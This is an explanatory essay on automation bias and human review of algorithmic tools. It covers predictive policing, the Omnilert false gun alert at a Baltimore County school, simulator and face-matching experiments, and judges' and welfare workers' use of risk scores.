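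The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reported that Spain's government announced a major overhaul of VioGén in January 2025, after questions about its effectiveness. The ministry described the changes as a scheduled update, according to Spain in English's *Spain overhauls ‘VioGén’ programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence* (2025).

Spain has entirely dropped another police tool, Veripol, which analysed reports of violent robbery to detect false ones. The National Police claimed in 2018 that it was more than 90% accurate, but stopped using it in October 2024 because its results had no validity in court, according to Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* (2025). The decision came three months after the European Union published its AI regulation, which classes polygraphs as high-risk. Such results can still do harm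 before a case reaches court, if a detective puts less effort into investigating a report that the software flags as probably false.

### When officers ignore the predictions

Geolitica, an American company called PredPol until 2021, sold software that used past crime reports to predict where and when particular crimes would occur. Journalists at The Markup checked 23,631 of its predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, from 25 February to 18 December 2018. Fewer than 100 of them, under 0.5%, matched a crime reported later (*Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes*, 2023).

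A prediction counted as a match only if the type of crime, the place and the time were all correct. The journalists used only predictions for locations that Plainfield police had not patrolled, so the failed predictions can't be explained by patrols scaring criminals away. Unreported crimes would not count as matches, however, so the true success rate may have been somewhat higher.

The success rate was low partly because the software made far more predictions than there were crimes to predict. Plainfield recorded only 336 crimes of the predicted types in that period, or a little over one a day, according to The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), while the software produced about 80 predictions a day. Even if each crime had matched a different prediction, only 1.4% of the predictions would have been correct. An officer who followed every prediction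 would almost always have gone to a place where the predicted crime did not happen.

Plainfield police told The Markup that they seldom used the predictions. That was sensible given those numbers, though nothing suggests that officers had measured the error rate before losing interest.

Neglect and rubber-stamping are easy to confuse because nobody examines the recommendation in either case, but officers act on the recommendations they rubber-stamp. If Plainfield's officers had rubber-stamped the predictions, they would have driven to 80 places a day and perhaps stopped people there with little justification. They neglected the predictions instead, so the software's errors cost the city money but hardly affected its residents. Urging officers to use the tool more could lead the same errors to harm residents.

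A police force could test whether officers ignore the software's predictions or rubber-stamp them by varying what it shows them. If it withheld the map of predicted locations on randomly chosen days and patrols went to the same places anyway, officers would be ignoring the map. If patrols followed the map, the force could add some locations picked at random. Officers who went to those just as readily would be rubber-stamping, while officers who went to the software's locations but skipped many of the random ones would be exercising some judgment.

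Few police forces have the records to compare predictions with what officers did, even in a simple way. For *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), The Markup asked 38 law-enforcement agencies for data showing when officers were in PredPol's prediction zones. Only Plainfield supplied more than a few days' worth, and none of the data matched the arrest reports perfectly. The National District Attorneys Association asked some of its members, and none had heard of the software featuring in a case. An officer could therefore have stopped someone partly because of a prediction without the prosecutor, defence lawyer or judge finding out.

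### A cancelled alert at a Baltimore County school

Live alerts should leave the best evidence of whether police follow the software, because somebody has to respond to each one. Baltimore County Public Schools in Maryland has used Omnilert, a system that searches school camera images for guns, since 2023. On the evening of 20 October 2025, it flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who was holding a bag of Doritos outside Kenwood High School after football practice. Reviewers cancelled the alert within about two minutes, but armed police came anyway.

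Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the county police, describes the official procedure. Trained school safety staff validate or cancel each alert and notify the police only of those they validate. Other recipients, including principals, get the alert and any cancellation "for awareness purposes". The table combines the official timeline with the students' allegations.

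| Who | What they had | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Omnilert's monitoring staff | The camera image | Forwarded it at 7.04 pm as a possible gun |
| Two school safety officials and a police sergeant | The same image | Cancelled the alert by 7.06 pm |
| The principal | The alert, and a cancellation notice that she said she had not noticed | Reported the alert to the school's police officer at 7.17 pm |
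| The school's police officer | The principal's report and, the students allege, a screenshot | Called the local precinct |
| Responding officers | A report of a suspicious person with a weapon and, the students allege, the image | Arrived from 7.23 pm, many with guns drawn, and handcuffed and searched the students |

The three reviewers of the AI gun alert correctly recognised a bag of crisps, according to the students' complaint, as described in International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. But their cancellation did not stop others from acting on the alert. Fifteen people, ten of them police, had received it at the same time as the reviewers, The Baltimore Banner reports. Although nothing was supposed to happen until a person had approved the alert, a principal with a phone could set off an armed response after the designated reviewers had refused one.

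Accounts differ on whether she knew that they had refused. School officials say she didn't. She told Maryland's Inspector General for Education that she noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff and speaking to police, who by then had cleared the grounds. The inspector general thought this plausible, since someone zooming in on the image on a phone could easily miss the text message cancelling the alert. The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, says that she overrode the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. The complaint reportedly says that she did not acknowledge the notice, which fits either version. If she had not seen it, she did not override anyone, because she believed she was passing on an open alert.

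The joint timeline puts the cancellation about 17 minutes before the first officer arrived, although CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* places it after the search.

It is less clear what the responding officers knew. Officers studied the picture together after the search, and several concluded that it looked more like a bag than a weapon, according to WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*. The students allege that the officers already had the picture and failed to look at it before drawing their guns. The police department said its officers responded appropriately to the information they were given. Safety staff had seen an unverified alert from a camera system, but by the time it reached the officers it had become a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. The response would probably have stopped if the school's officer or the precinct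 had asked whether safety staff had validated the alert.

They had good reason to ask. Baltimore County staff had received thousands of Omnilert alerts, and fewer than 1% had required a call to the police. The students say this alert had a 90% confidence rating, but that rating, like the 93% in Robert Dillon's case, is not the probability that the alert was right. Given only that Omnilert had sent an alert, the chance that it warranted a police response was below 1%.

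Omnilert says that it sends human reviewers anything that could be a firearm because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* reports that the same system failed to detect a gun before a deadly shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025. Making the software less sensitive would reduce the false alarms but could let more real guns through, so the system depends on reviewers and on everyone respecting their cancellations. Omnilert also says that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

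The inspector general found no racial bias in the alert and said the software does not consider race. Allen's family, who are Black, still believe race played a part. Leaving race out of a program's inputs doesn't guarantee equal error rates, as is clear from face recognition. A count of false alerts by race would be better evidence.

Allen and three other students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation* page. They want damages and a ban on the system until the county has adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations. The schools and police declined to comment, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

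The inspector general had already recommended training twice a year, reviewing how many people receive alerts, and using the Omnilert app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. Those changes should make a cancellation harder to miss. But WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the inspector general also found that the schools lose control of an alert once the police are involved, so the changes would not help a patrol officer who hears only that someone at a school has a weapon.

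## Why do people approve wrong recommendations?

Reviewers in Baltimore County rejected a false gun alert, but detectives in Fargo accepted a false face match. Psychologists who study such failures look for automation bias, and they distinguish two kinds of error. The Fargo detectives made an error of commission, which means following bad automated advice. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the automation did not flag it, as did any Centcom staff who assumed the record on the Minab school was current because Maven had not flagged it.

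### The flight simulator

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without a computerised aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, details what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students flew short simulated flights, using a joystick to stay on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

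The aid missed six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid overlooked 41% of the events it missed, compared with 3% for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although instruments on the same screen contradicted those instructions.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) wrote that the gap "should set off alarm bells". The overall scores are more reassuring, because students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events and those without it to about 84. Students with the aid got about eleven more right on the 88 events where it worked and about six fewer on the other twelve. If they had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, the benefit would have disappeared once the aid was wrong on about one event in five.

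An institution could reasonably accept that tradeoff, but it could not then claim that the students were a safeguard against the aid's errors, because those were the errors they were worst at catching.

### Why people stop looking

The students who followed wrong instructions may have ignored the gauges, or they may have read them and believed the computer instead. Skitka tried to separate these explanations by asking 70 other students to imagine an aircraft in trouble. The computer reported a fire in one engine, but the gauges showed that the other was failing. The students knew how reliable each source was and generally chose the more reliable one, showing no overall preference for the computer. A similar study about a car gave the same result.

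People therefore seem to weigh contrary evidence sensibly when someone shows it to them. This suggests that the students in the simulator had not looked, although the evidence is only indirect because it comes from a written scenario with no joystick to manage. The difference between being shown evidence and having to find it matters for Minab, where reviewers would have had to search for the analyst's remarks about the changed site.

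Accurate software discourages people from checking its recommendations, because errors become rare. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a 2016 review in which people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose a thorough check takes five minutes. If 10% of recommendations are wrong, a reviewer finds an error about every 50 minutes. If 1% are wrong, finding one takes more than eight hours on average, and a reviewer who approves everything unchecked will be right 99 times in 100. But software may also help people catch rare errors. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* reports that the technology helps people spot uncommon mismatches but can also bias them.

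A heavy workload leaves people less attention for checking recommendations. The simulator's aid did not reduce the workload, since students who had one tracked the target no better and found the task just as hard. People also defer more when the judgment is difficult. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that an algorithm's answer swayed people more when the faces were masked. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that people also relied more on automation when they were short of time. The 20 seconds that the Israeli officer B. described for each name from Lavender would make independent judgment difficult even if he had wanted to exercise it.

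People who always rely on software may also lose the skill to check it, and then defer to it because they doubt themselves. The experiments described here lasted only minutes or hours, so they could not detect this. Jack Shanahan's remark about the withering of American targeting is evidence that expertise can fade, but not that software causes it to.

### How an earlier answer shifts a judgment

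Reviewers who examine the evidence may still judge it differently once they know the machine's answer. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020), 376 volunteers looked at a booklet of difficult face pairs and judged whether each pair showed the same person. Some volunteers saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", attributed to either a computer or a human. Each pair had one label in half of the labelled booklets and the opposite label in the other half.

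| Label on the pair | Different people judged the same | Same person correctly recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The researchers analysed these figures with signal detection theory, which models a person as sensing how alike two faces are and answering "same" if the likeness exceeds an internal threshold. Let H and F be the shares of matching and non-matching pairs, respectively, that people call the same, and let z be a function that converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. The ability to tell faces apart is d′ = z(H) − z(F), and the threshold is c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2.

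The labels made no clear difference to how well volunteers could distinguish the faces (d′ was 1.24 for pairs labelled "same" and 1.38 for pairs labelled "different"). But the threshold fell from 0.27 to 0.05, meaning that volunteers accepted less resemblance as proof of a match if the label said "same". Telling them to pay more attention might therefore have changed little.

Labels from humans and computers had almost the same effect, although more volunteers said they distrusted identifications made by people than by computers. Some of what looks like automation bias may be deference to any earlier answer. If so, a detective who gets a name from an analyst would be as likely to defer to it as the analyst who got it from the software.

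The label mattered less than the difficulty of the task, since volunteers who saw no label still judged 19% of the non-matching pairs to be the same person. Howard and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people compared a face with eight candidates that an algorithm had chosen for their similarity, and answered correctly less than 70% of the time. They warn that people and algorithms may have trouble with the same facial features.

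### Simulated decisions to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) raised the apparent stakes by presenting their task as drone warfare and reminding participants that mistakes could kill children. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could revise it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

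In a laboratory experiment with 135 participants, people reversed their identification in 58% of cases when a robot disagreed with them, and their accuracy in those rounds fell from 72% to 54%. In an online experiment with 423 participants, they reversed it in 67% of cases, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%, which is worse than guessing. The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants reversed 65% of their answers when a plain machine disagreed by text and 68% when an animated humanoid disagreed.

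The researchers call this overtrust, but the participants did not know that the advice was random. They had only a fleeting memory to check it against, and in the online experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Deferring to a more capable partner is reasonable, but they were wrong to think the robot was more capable. The researchers did not include a human adviser, so the results can't show whether people would have deferred less to a person.

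The experiment resembles some real targeting in one respect, because nobody told participants afterwards whether they had been right. The same was reportedly true of the officers who handled strikes on junior suspects in Gaza.

### Overseers of a discriminatory AI

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) studied human oversight of hiring and lending decisions for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. According to the Commission, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany took part. Some received advice from an AI that discriminated, and others from one designed to be fair.

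Gaudeul and colleagues reported that the professionals followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. If reviewers are as likely to refuse fair advice as discriminatory advice, review cannot filter out discrimination, however often they refuse. According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), the fair AI reduced gender bias but did not remove the influence of the overseers' own biases.

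People may approve wrong recommendations partly because discrimination is hard to see in a single case. A bank officer who reads one refused application can find a plausible reason for the refusal, and the pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds of applications. Similarly, a police officer who checks one face match can't easily notice that a system makes more mistakes about Black people.

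### When people reject good advice

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject algorithmic advice in favour of human judgment, even when the algorithm is more reliable. *Demographic influences on trust in artificial intelligence across cognitive domains* describes it as a reaction to seeing an algorithm make mistakes, and says that people are also more sceptical when the stakes are high. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, participants often doubted that a robot adviser could understand right and wrong. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer". These comments don't show how often participants would follow the robot's advice.

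Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. Teaching every officer to distrust computers could cause more such errors.

Experience with AI seems to affect both automation bias and aversion to algorithms. In a study published in 2024, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice said to come from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to algorithms. Those who knew a little more were prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew the most.

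This pattern suggests that a short introduction to AI could make reviewers worse before further training made them better, but the study compared different people and did not follow anyone through training.

### West Point cadets and the public

In 2026, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to classify each aircraft by its wings and tail. The researchers analyzed only the easier rounds, in which the picture contained enough information to check the advice.

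Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all the rounds analysed, and the public did so in 9.0%. The rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public when the researchers counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for factors such as age and practice scores. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser with extensive testing (8.5%) as for one still in testing (4.6%), while comparable members of the public did so at nearly the same rate for both.

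The researchers report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and they conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. This rejection rate is probably misleading, because it appears to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer. The 702 members of the public each had five easy rounds, and AI gave the advice in about 45% of them, or roughly 1,580 rounds, which is close to the study's total of 1,592. If so, someone who was already right and kept their answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

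The comparison of responses to wrong advice is more useful, but it doesn't show that West Point's training made the difference. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI had become much more familiar. The cadets also scored higher in practice, 77% against 52%, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. Statistical adjustment can reduce these differences, but the study still isn't a trial of training. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

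Holbrook's participants also committed to an answer before hearing any advice, but they reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. The aircraft test probably came out so differently partly because people in its easier rounds could check the picture against a guide. The tests differ in other ways, but the contrast fits the idea that a reviewer needs evidence to resist bad advice.

### Pressure for output and the cost of refusing

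A reviewer can approve wrong recommendations without any automation bias. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies in decisions made at senior levels. They consider early reports that Lavender operators had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect", and think the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. B. described a 20-second check and an order to adopt the lists. If he is right, his superiors had already decided how far to trust the lists, a choice that an experiment on automation bias would have left to him.

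None of these experiments reproduced a commander demanding more targets, but they hint that reviewers might lean towards refusing strikes without that pressure. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people blame a harmful action more than an equally harmful failure to act. Holbrook's participants were likewise more reluctant to reclassify civilians as enemies than enemies as civilians.

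An institution can reverse that leaning through what it punishes. Suppose a reviewer considers only the personal consequences. Let p be the chance that a recommendation is wrong, q the chance that somebody later discovers the error and traces it to the reviewer, L how much the blame would hurt the reviewer, and R how much refusing would. The reviewer will approve whenever p × q × L is less than R. If p is 10% and q is 5%, the reviewer will refuse only if the blame would hurt more than 200 times as much as refusing. An army that stops assessing its strikes pushes q towards zero. B. said that superiors shouted at officers for more targets, which raises R. A wrong approval mostly harms other people, such as the family in the house or Angela Lipps.

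### What training, warnings and accountability changed

Skitka's second simulator experiment tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs with the same kind of aid. Some students were told that they could check the aid's instructions, and others that they had to. A third group was also told about errors of commission and omission and how to avoid them. For half the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction.

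Other researchers have tested accountability and explanations. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried to make professional pilots feel accountable for how they used cockpit automation. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, a Parliament Magazine article by researchers, describes an experiment in which people received an explanation of an algorithm and used the algorithm over several rounds. Holbrook and colleagues cite a meal-planning study that made people think harder before relying on an AI.

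| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Telling students that they must verify | No significant change in either kind of error |
| Displaying "Verify" with each instruction | No significant change |
| Adding a second crew member | No significant change |
| Teaching students about both kinds of error | 2.59 wrong instructions followed out of six, against 3.84 with ordinary training, but no change in omissions |
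| Making pilots accountable | No significant change |
| Explaining the algorithm and repeating the task | People did not learn to disregard poor advice |
| Prompting deliberate thought about meals | Less overtrust |

Of the measures tried in the simulator, teaching students about the errors worked best, but they still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The teaching did not reduce omissions, possibly because a student who has received no message has nothing to check. Adding a second crew member did not help, which is a bad sign for institutions that rely on several signatures. However, the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to solve, and a reviewer with no other duties might do better.

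Pilots who said they felt personally accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. An honest officer could similarly remember checking a match against evidence that was never in the file, so interviews alone are a poor way to audit a review.

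Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The review favours designs that make people verify the output independently. One such design makes people think before they see the AI's answer. Evidence from meal planning gives it some support, but people planning meals would eat the result, whereas a targeting officer would not suffer the consequences of a mistake.

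### From the laboratory to strikes and arrests

These experiments show that people can follow bad advice despite contrary evidence available to them. They can't tell us how often this happens in Gaza, Iran or Fargo, because the results varied so much when the task changed. They may overstate or understate the problem. Holbrook's robot disagreed at random in half the rounds. Real software is usually right more often, which could make its users less watchful than the participants were. But real investigators also have sources that participants lacked, and often weeks to consult them. Fargo's detectives could have asked for bank records, but none of these experiments measured whether people bother to seek evidence that takes days to arrive.

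Results from pilots, bankers and recruiters suggest that professional experience does not remove the problem. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) examine incidents involving Tesla cars, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and American air defence, and conclude that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users into obvious errors. These incidents show that the effect seen in the laboratory has counterparts outside it. But investigators chose them because something went wrong, so they are weak evidence of how often trained people catch a machine's mistakes.

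Maven now includes language models, whose advice may be harder to resist than the labels, short messages and scripted remarks in most of these experiments. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* warns that people struggle to tell whether persuasive AI-generated text is correct. An officer can at least compare the photograph that comes with a wrong face match, but a wrong intelligence summary may come with fluent reasons. Checking it means going back to the original reports, the work the software was supposed to save.

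## Does human review improve on the machine's decisions?

Participants in laboratory experiments spend about an hour on invented cases. Judges and welfare workers have used risk scores for years, and researchers can compare many of their decisions with what happened afterwards.

### Person, machine, or both

A useful test compares a person deciding alone, the machine deciding alone, and a person who sees the machine's recommendation. If people decide better with the software than without it, an institution has a reason to buy the software. But accuracy is a reason to keep the reviewer only if the person with the machine also decides better than the machine alone.

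*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, explains why either the judge or the software might predict better. The software uses only recorded facts, such as age and criminal history. A judge can also consider relevant facts missing from the data, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, but is affected by noise, such as fatigue. An override based on the missing facts can correct the software, while one based on noise replaces a consistent prediction with an arbitrary one.

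An override is therefore valuable only if it is better than the recommendation it replaces. In the earlier notation, e is the machine's error rate, d the share of errors caught and r the share of correct recommendations refused. For a yes-or-no decision, review reduces the total number of errors only if:

e × d > (1 − e) × r

Suppose the machine gets 100 of 1,000 recommendations wrong, and the reviewer catches 30% of those but also rejects 5% of the correct ones. The reviewer corrects 30 errors and creates 45. The share of approved recommendations that are wrong falls from 10% to 7.6%, but the total number of errors rises from 100 to 115.

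The review may still be worth having if wrong approvals do more harm than wrong refusals. In this example, they would have to do more than 1.5 times as much. That is plausible for an air strike, since an army can return to a target it refused but cannot undo a strike on the wrong house.

### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would later be removed from home or be reported again. If the score for removal was 18 or more, the tool marked the investigation as mandatory, though a worker could skip it with a supervisor's approval.

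The county later found that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros for parts of a family's history, so the tool had displayed some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen.

Workers investigated 66% of the calls marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those the tool had marked as mandatory by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. After visiting the families, social workers opened a case in more than half of the investigations of underscored calls, compared with 15% of the rest, so the extra suspicion was often justified.

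By the counterfactual test, this approval was a real but unreliable check. Workers still investigated most of the calls that the tool had wrongly marked as mandatory, although some of those calls may have warranted investigation for other reasons. For calls scored below the highest range, they showed no clear tendency to correct scores that were too high.

The workers had information that the software lacked. They had heard the call, and they could open the county's records and read the family history that the faulty queries had turned into zeros. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this probably helped, but could not test each factor separately.

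The county's records were correct but the software misread them, so opening the file could expose the error. At Minab, the record itself was out of date.

### Judges with risk scores

In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using risk scores to divert low-risk, nonviolent offenders from prison and jail. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders whose scores were just above or below the cutoff. Those who narrowly qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

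Judges clearly considered the score, but they diverted fewer than half of those recommended for diversion. Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible and ineligible offenders before and after the change and found no net effect on incarceration or sentence length for nonviolent offenders, and no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

Many of the overrides were deliberate. Young people reoffend more often, so they received high scores, but judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it rose by only 4. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that following every recommendation would have reduced incarceration overall but led to longer sentences for the young.

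Sparing a high-risk 19-year-old looks like an error if the only aim is to prevent reoffending, but not to a judge who thinks a teenager deserves less blame. Similarly, a commander who refuses to bomb a correctly identified fighter because the fighter's children are at home has not misidentified him.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, measured accuracy more directly. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests in which a judge either released the person on a signature or demanded cash bail. For a randomly chosen half of the cases, the judge received a risk score and a recommendation.

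Such studies face the selective labels problem. If a judge demands bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done after release on a signature. Randomisation partly solves this, because both groups should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released on a signature. Researchers can then compare the share of each group who were released on a signature and did stay out of trouble. If that share is lower in one group, the judge must have demanded more unnecessary bail there.

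The judge's decisions matched the software's recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it, and in about 75% when the judge had. Seeing it did not significantly change the judge's error rate. The software recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge required it in 25%. Always following the software would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. Llama 3, a 2024 language model far weaker than current ones, was also harsher than the judge.

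These results are interim and depend on how one weighs the errors. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge alone was clearly better than the score alone if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a new offence after release. At lower ratios, the data did not show that either was better.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions in another American court system and found a much less favorable result for judges. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm would have, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, and Angelova and colleagues report that these judges were less likely to overreact to highly salient events. An average over all reviewers can therefore hide a few whose overrides improve decisions, and an institution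 could find them only by checking each person's overrides against outcomes.

The two bail studies don't necessarily conflict. A judge can improve on a tool that is too harsh by being more lenient, but the same leniency would make decisions worse if the tool were better calibrated.

Recommendations also change decisions without making judges better informed. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, apparently because they reduced judges' liability for mistakes. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain as the vote approached. Pretrial misconduct barely changed, so public scrutiny made judges follow the software more often without improving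 how they used it.

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that simple decision trees using a few cues can accurately model judges' bail decisions. This suggests that judges seldom rely on the unusual facts that would justify an override, although the power to override remains useful when the data are wrong or a case is exceptional. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, cites a more worrying result by Sele and Chugunova, whose human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. Allegheny's call workers, by contrast, were more likely to intervene on the least accurate ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions across courts.

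### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measures differences in average performance with Hedges' g, which is expressed in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than people or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

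The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One research team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks, illustrate the pattern:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
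| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment. If so, human review works worst when the machine is better at the task than the people checking it, which is also when institutions most want reassurance.

People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, as armies and police say they do in theirs. But results varied enormously between experiments, and few tasks resembled an arrest or a strike. The comparison is also slightly biased against the human and machine together, because luck helps determine which of them looks better alone in a small experiment. Average accuracy doesn't reflect the value of a reviewer who makes small mistakes but stops a rare disaster.

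Vaccaro and colleagues suggest giving the AI only the parts of a decision that it clearly does better than people. Only three of the experiments tried this, and the gain was not statistically significant. The idea still fits face recognition well. Software can search millions of photographs, which no detective can do, and a detective can then find out where a suspect was on the day of the crime.

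### Errors without the machine

An institution may be better off with the software than it was before, even if its human reviewers are poor. Mistaken eyewitnesses helped convict many Americans whom DNA tests later cleared, often in cases from before police used face searches. Volunteers in the experiment by Howard and colleagues made many false matches even when they received no advice. A fair test of face recognition would compare arrests that began with a face search to those that began with a witness or a tip, but police do not publish the numbers needed.

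People also make targeting errors, as in the Kabul strike and the USS Vincennes's downing of the airliner. In a rare direct comparison, the Pentagon's figures for Maven showed that analysts identified objects much more accurately than the software, so the analysts had a good chance of improving on the software if they had time to look. Better software could be more accurate than analysts.

Researchers can also exaggerate how badly people decide. Stevenson and Doleac cite a simulation in which an algorithm cut crime by up to 24% without increasing the jail population. They think such studies may overstate judges' errors by treating deliberate leniency towards the young as bad prediction.

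The number of mistakes depends on the number of decisions as well as the error rate. A unit that selects 100 targets by hand and gets 15 wrong makes fewer mistakes than one that approves 1,000 and gets 50 wrong, although the second unit's error rate is a third of the first's.

### Oversight policies without evidence

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. He found that they rest on an unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and he argues that the evidence suggests people can't do what the policies ask.

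Workers in Allegheny County corrected some of the tool's errors, so it is too strong to say that people there can't do so. Green's criticism of policymakers is harder to answer, because they can order an official to review each recommendation without providing a recorded phone call, a second database or years of practice without the software. The same rule may therefore work in one office and fail in another, and only measurements in each office would show whether it works there.

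### From courts and welfare offices to strikes and arrests

Judges are willing to override software, but soldiers and police are probably less so, because they work under orders and lack judges' independence. *Risk Assessment as Policy*, an article on American immigration detention, describes officers who almost never overrode their tool's recommendations to detain, and suggests that a lack of independence may explain this.

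| Reviewer | Recommendation | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia judges | Diversion from prison or jail | 57% |
| Dane County judge | Cash bail | 48% |
| Allegheny call workers | Mandatory investigation | 34% |
| US immigration officers | Detention | Almost none |

These rates show how differently people treat recommendations from one job to another, but not whether the person or the machine was right. Spanish police reportedly left about 95% of VioGén's scores unchanged, which is closer to the immigration officers' rate than to the judges'.

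The tasks also differ. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found aversion to algorithms in predictions about the future, and automation bias in diagnosis, where the truth can be known at the time. A judge can't look up whether a defendant will reoffend, but Angela Lipps's bank records showed whether she had been in Fargo. A detective therefore has a better chance than a judge of proving the software wrong, but may also be more inclined to believe it.

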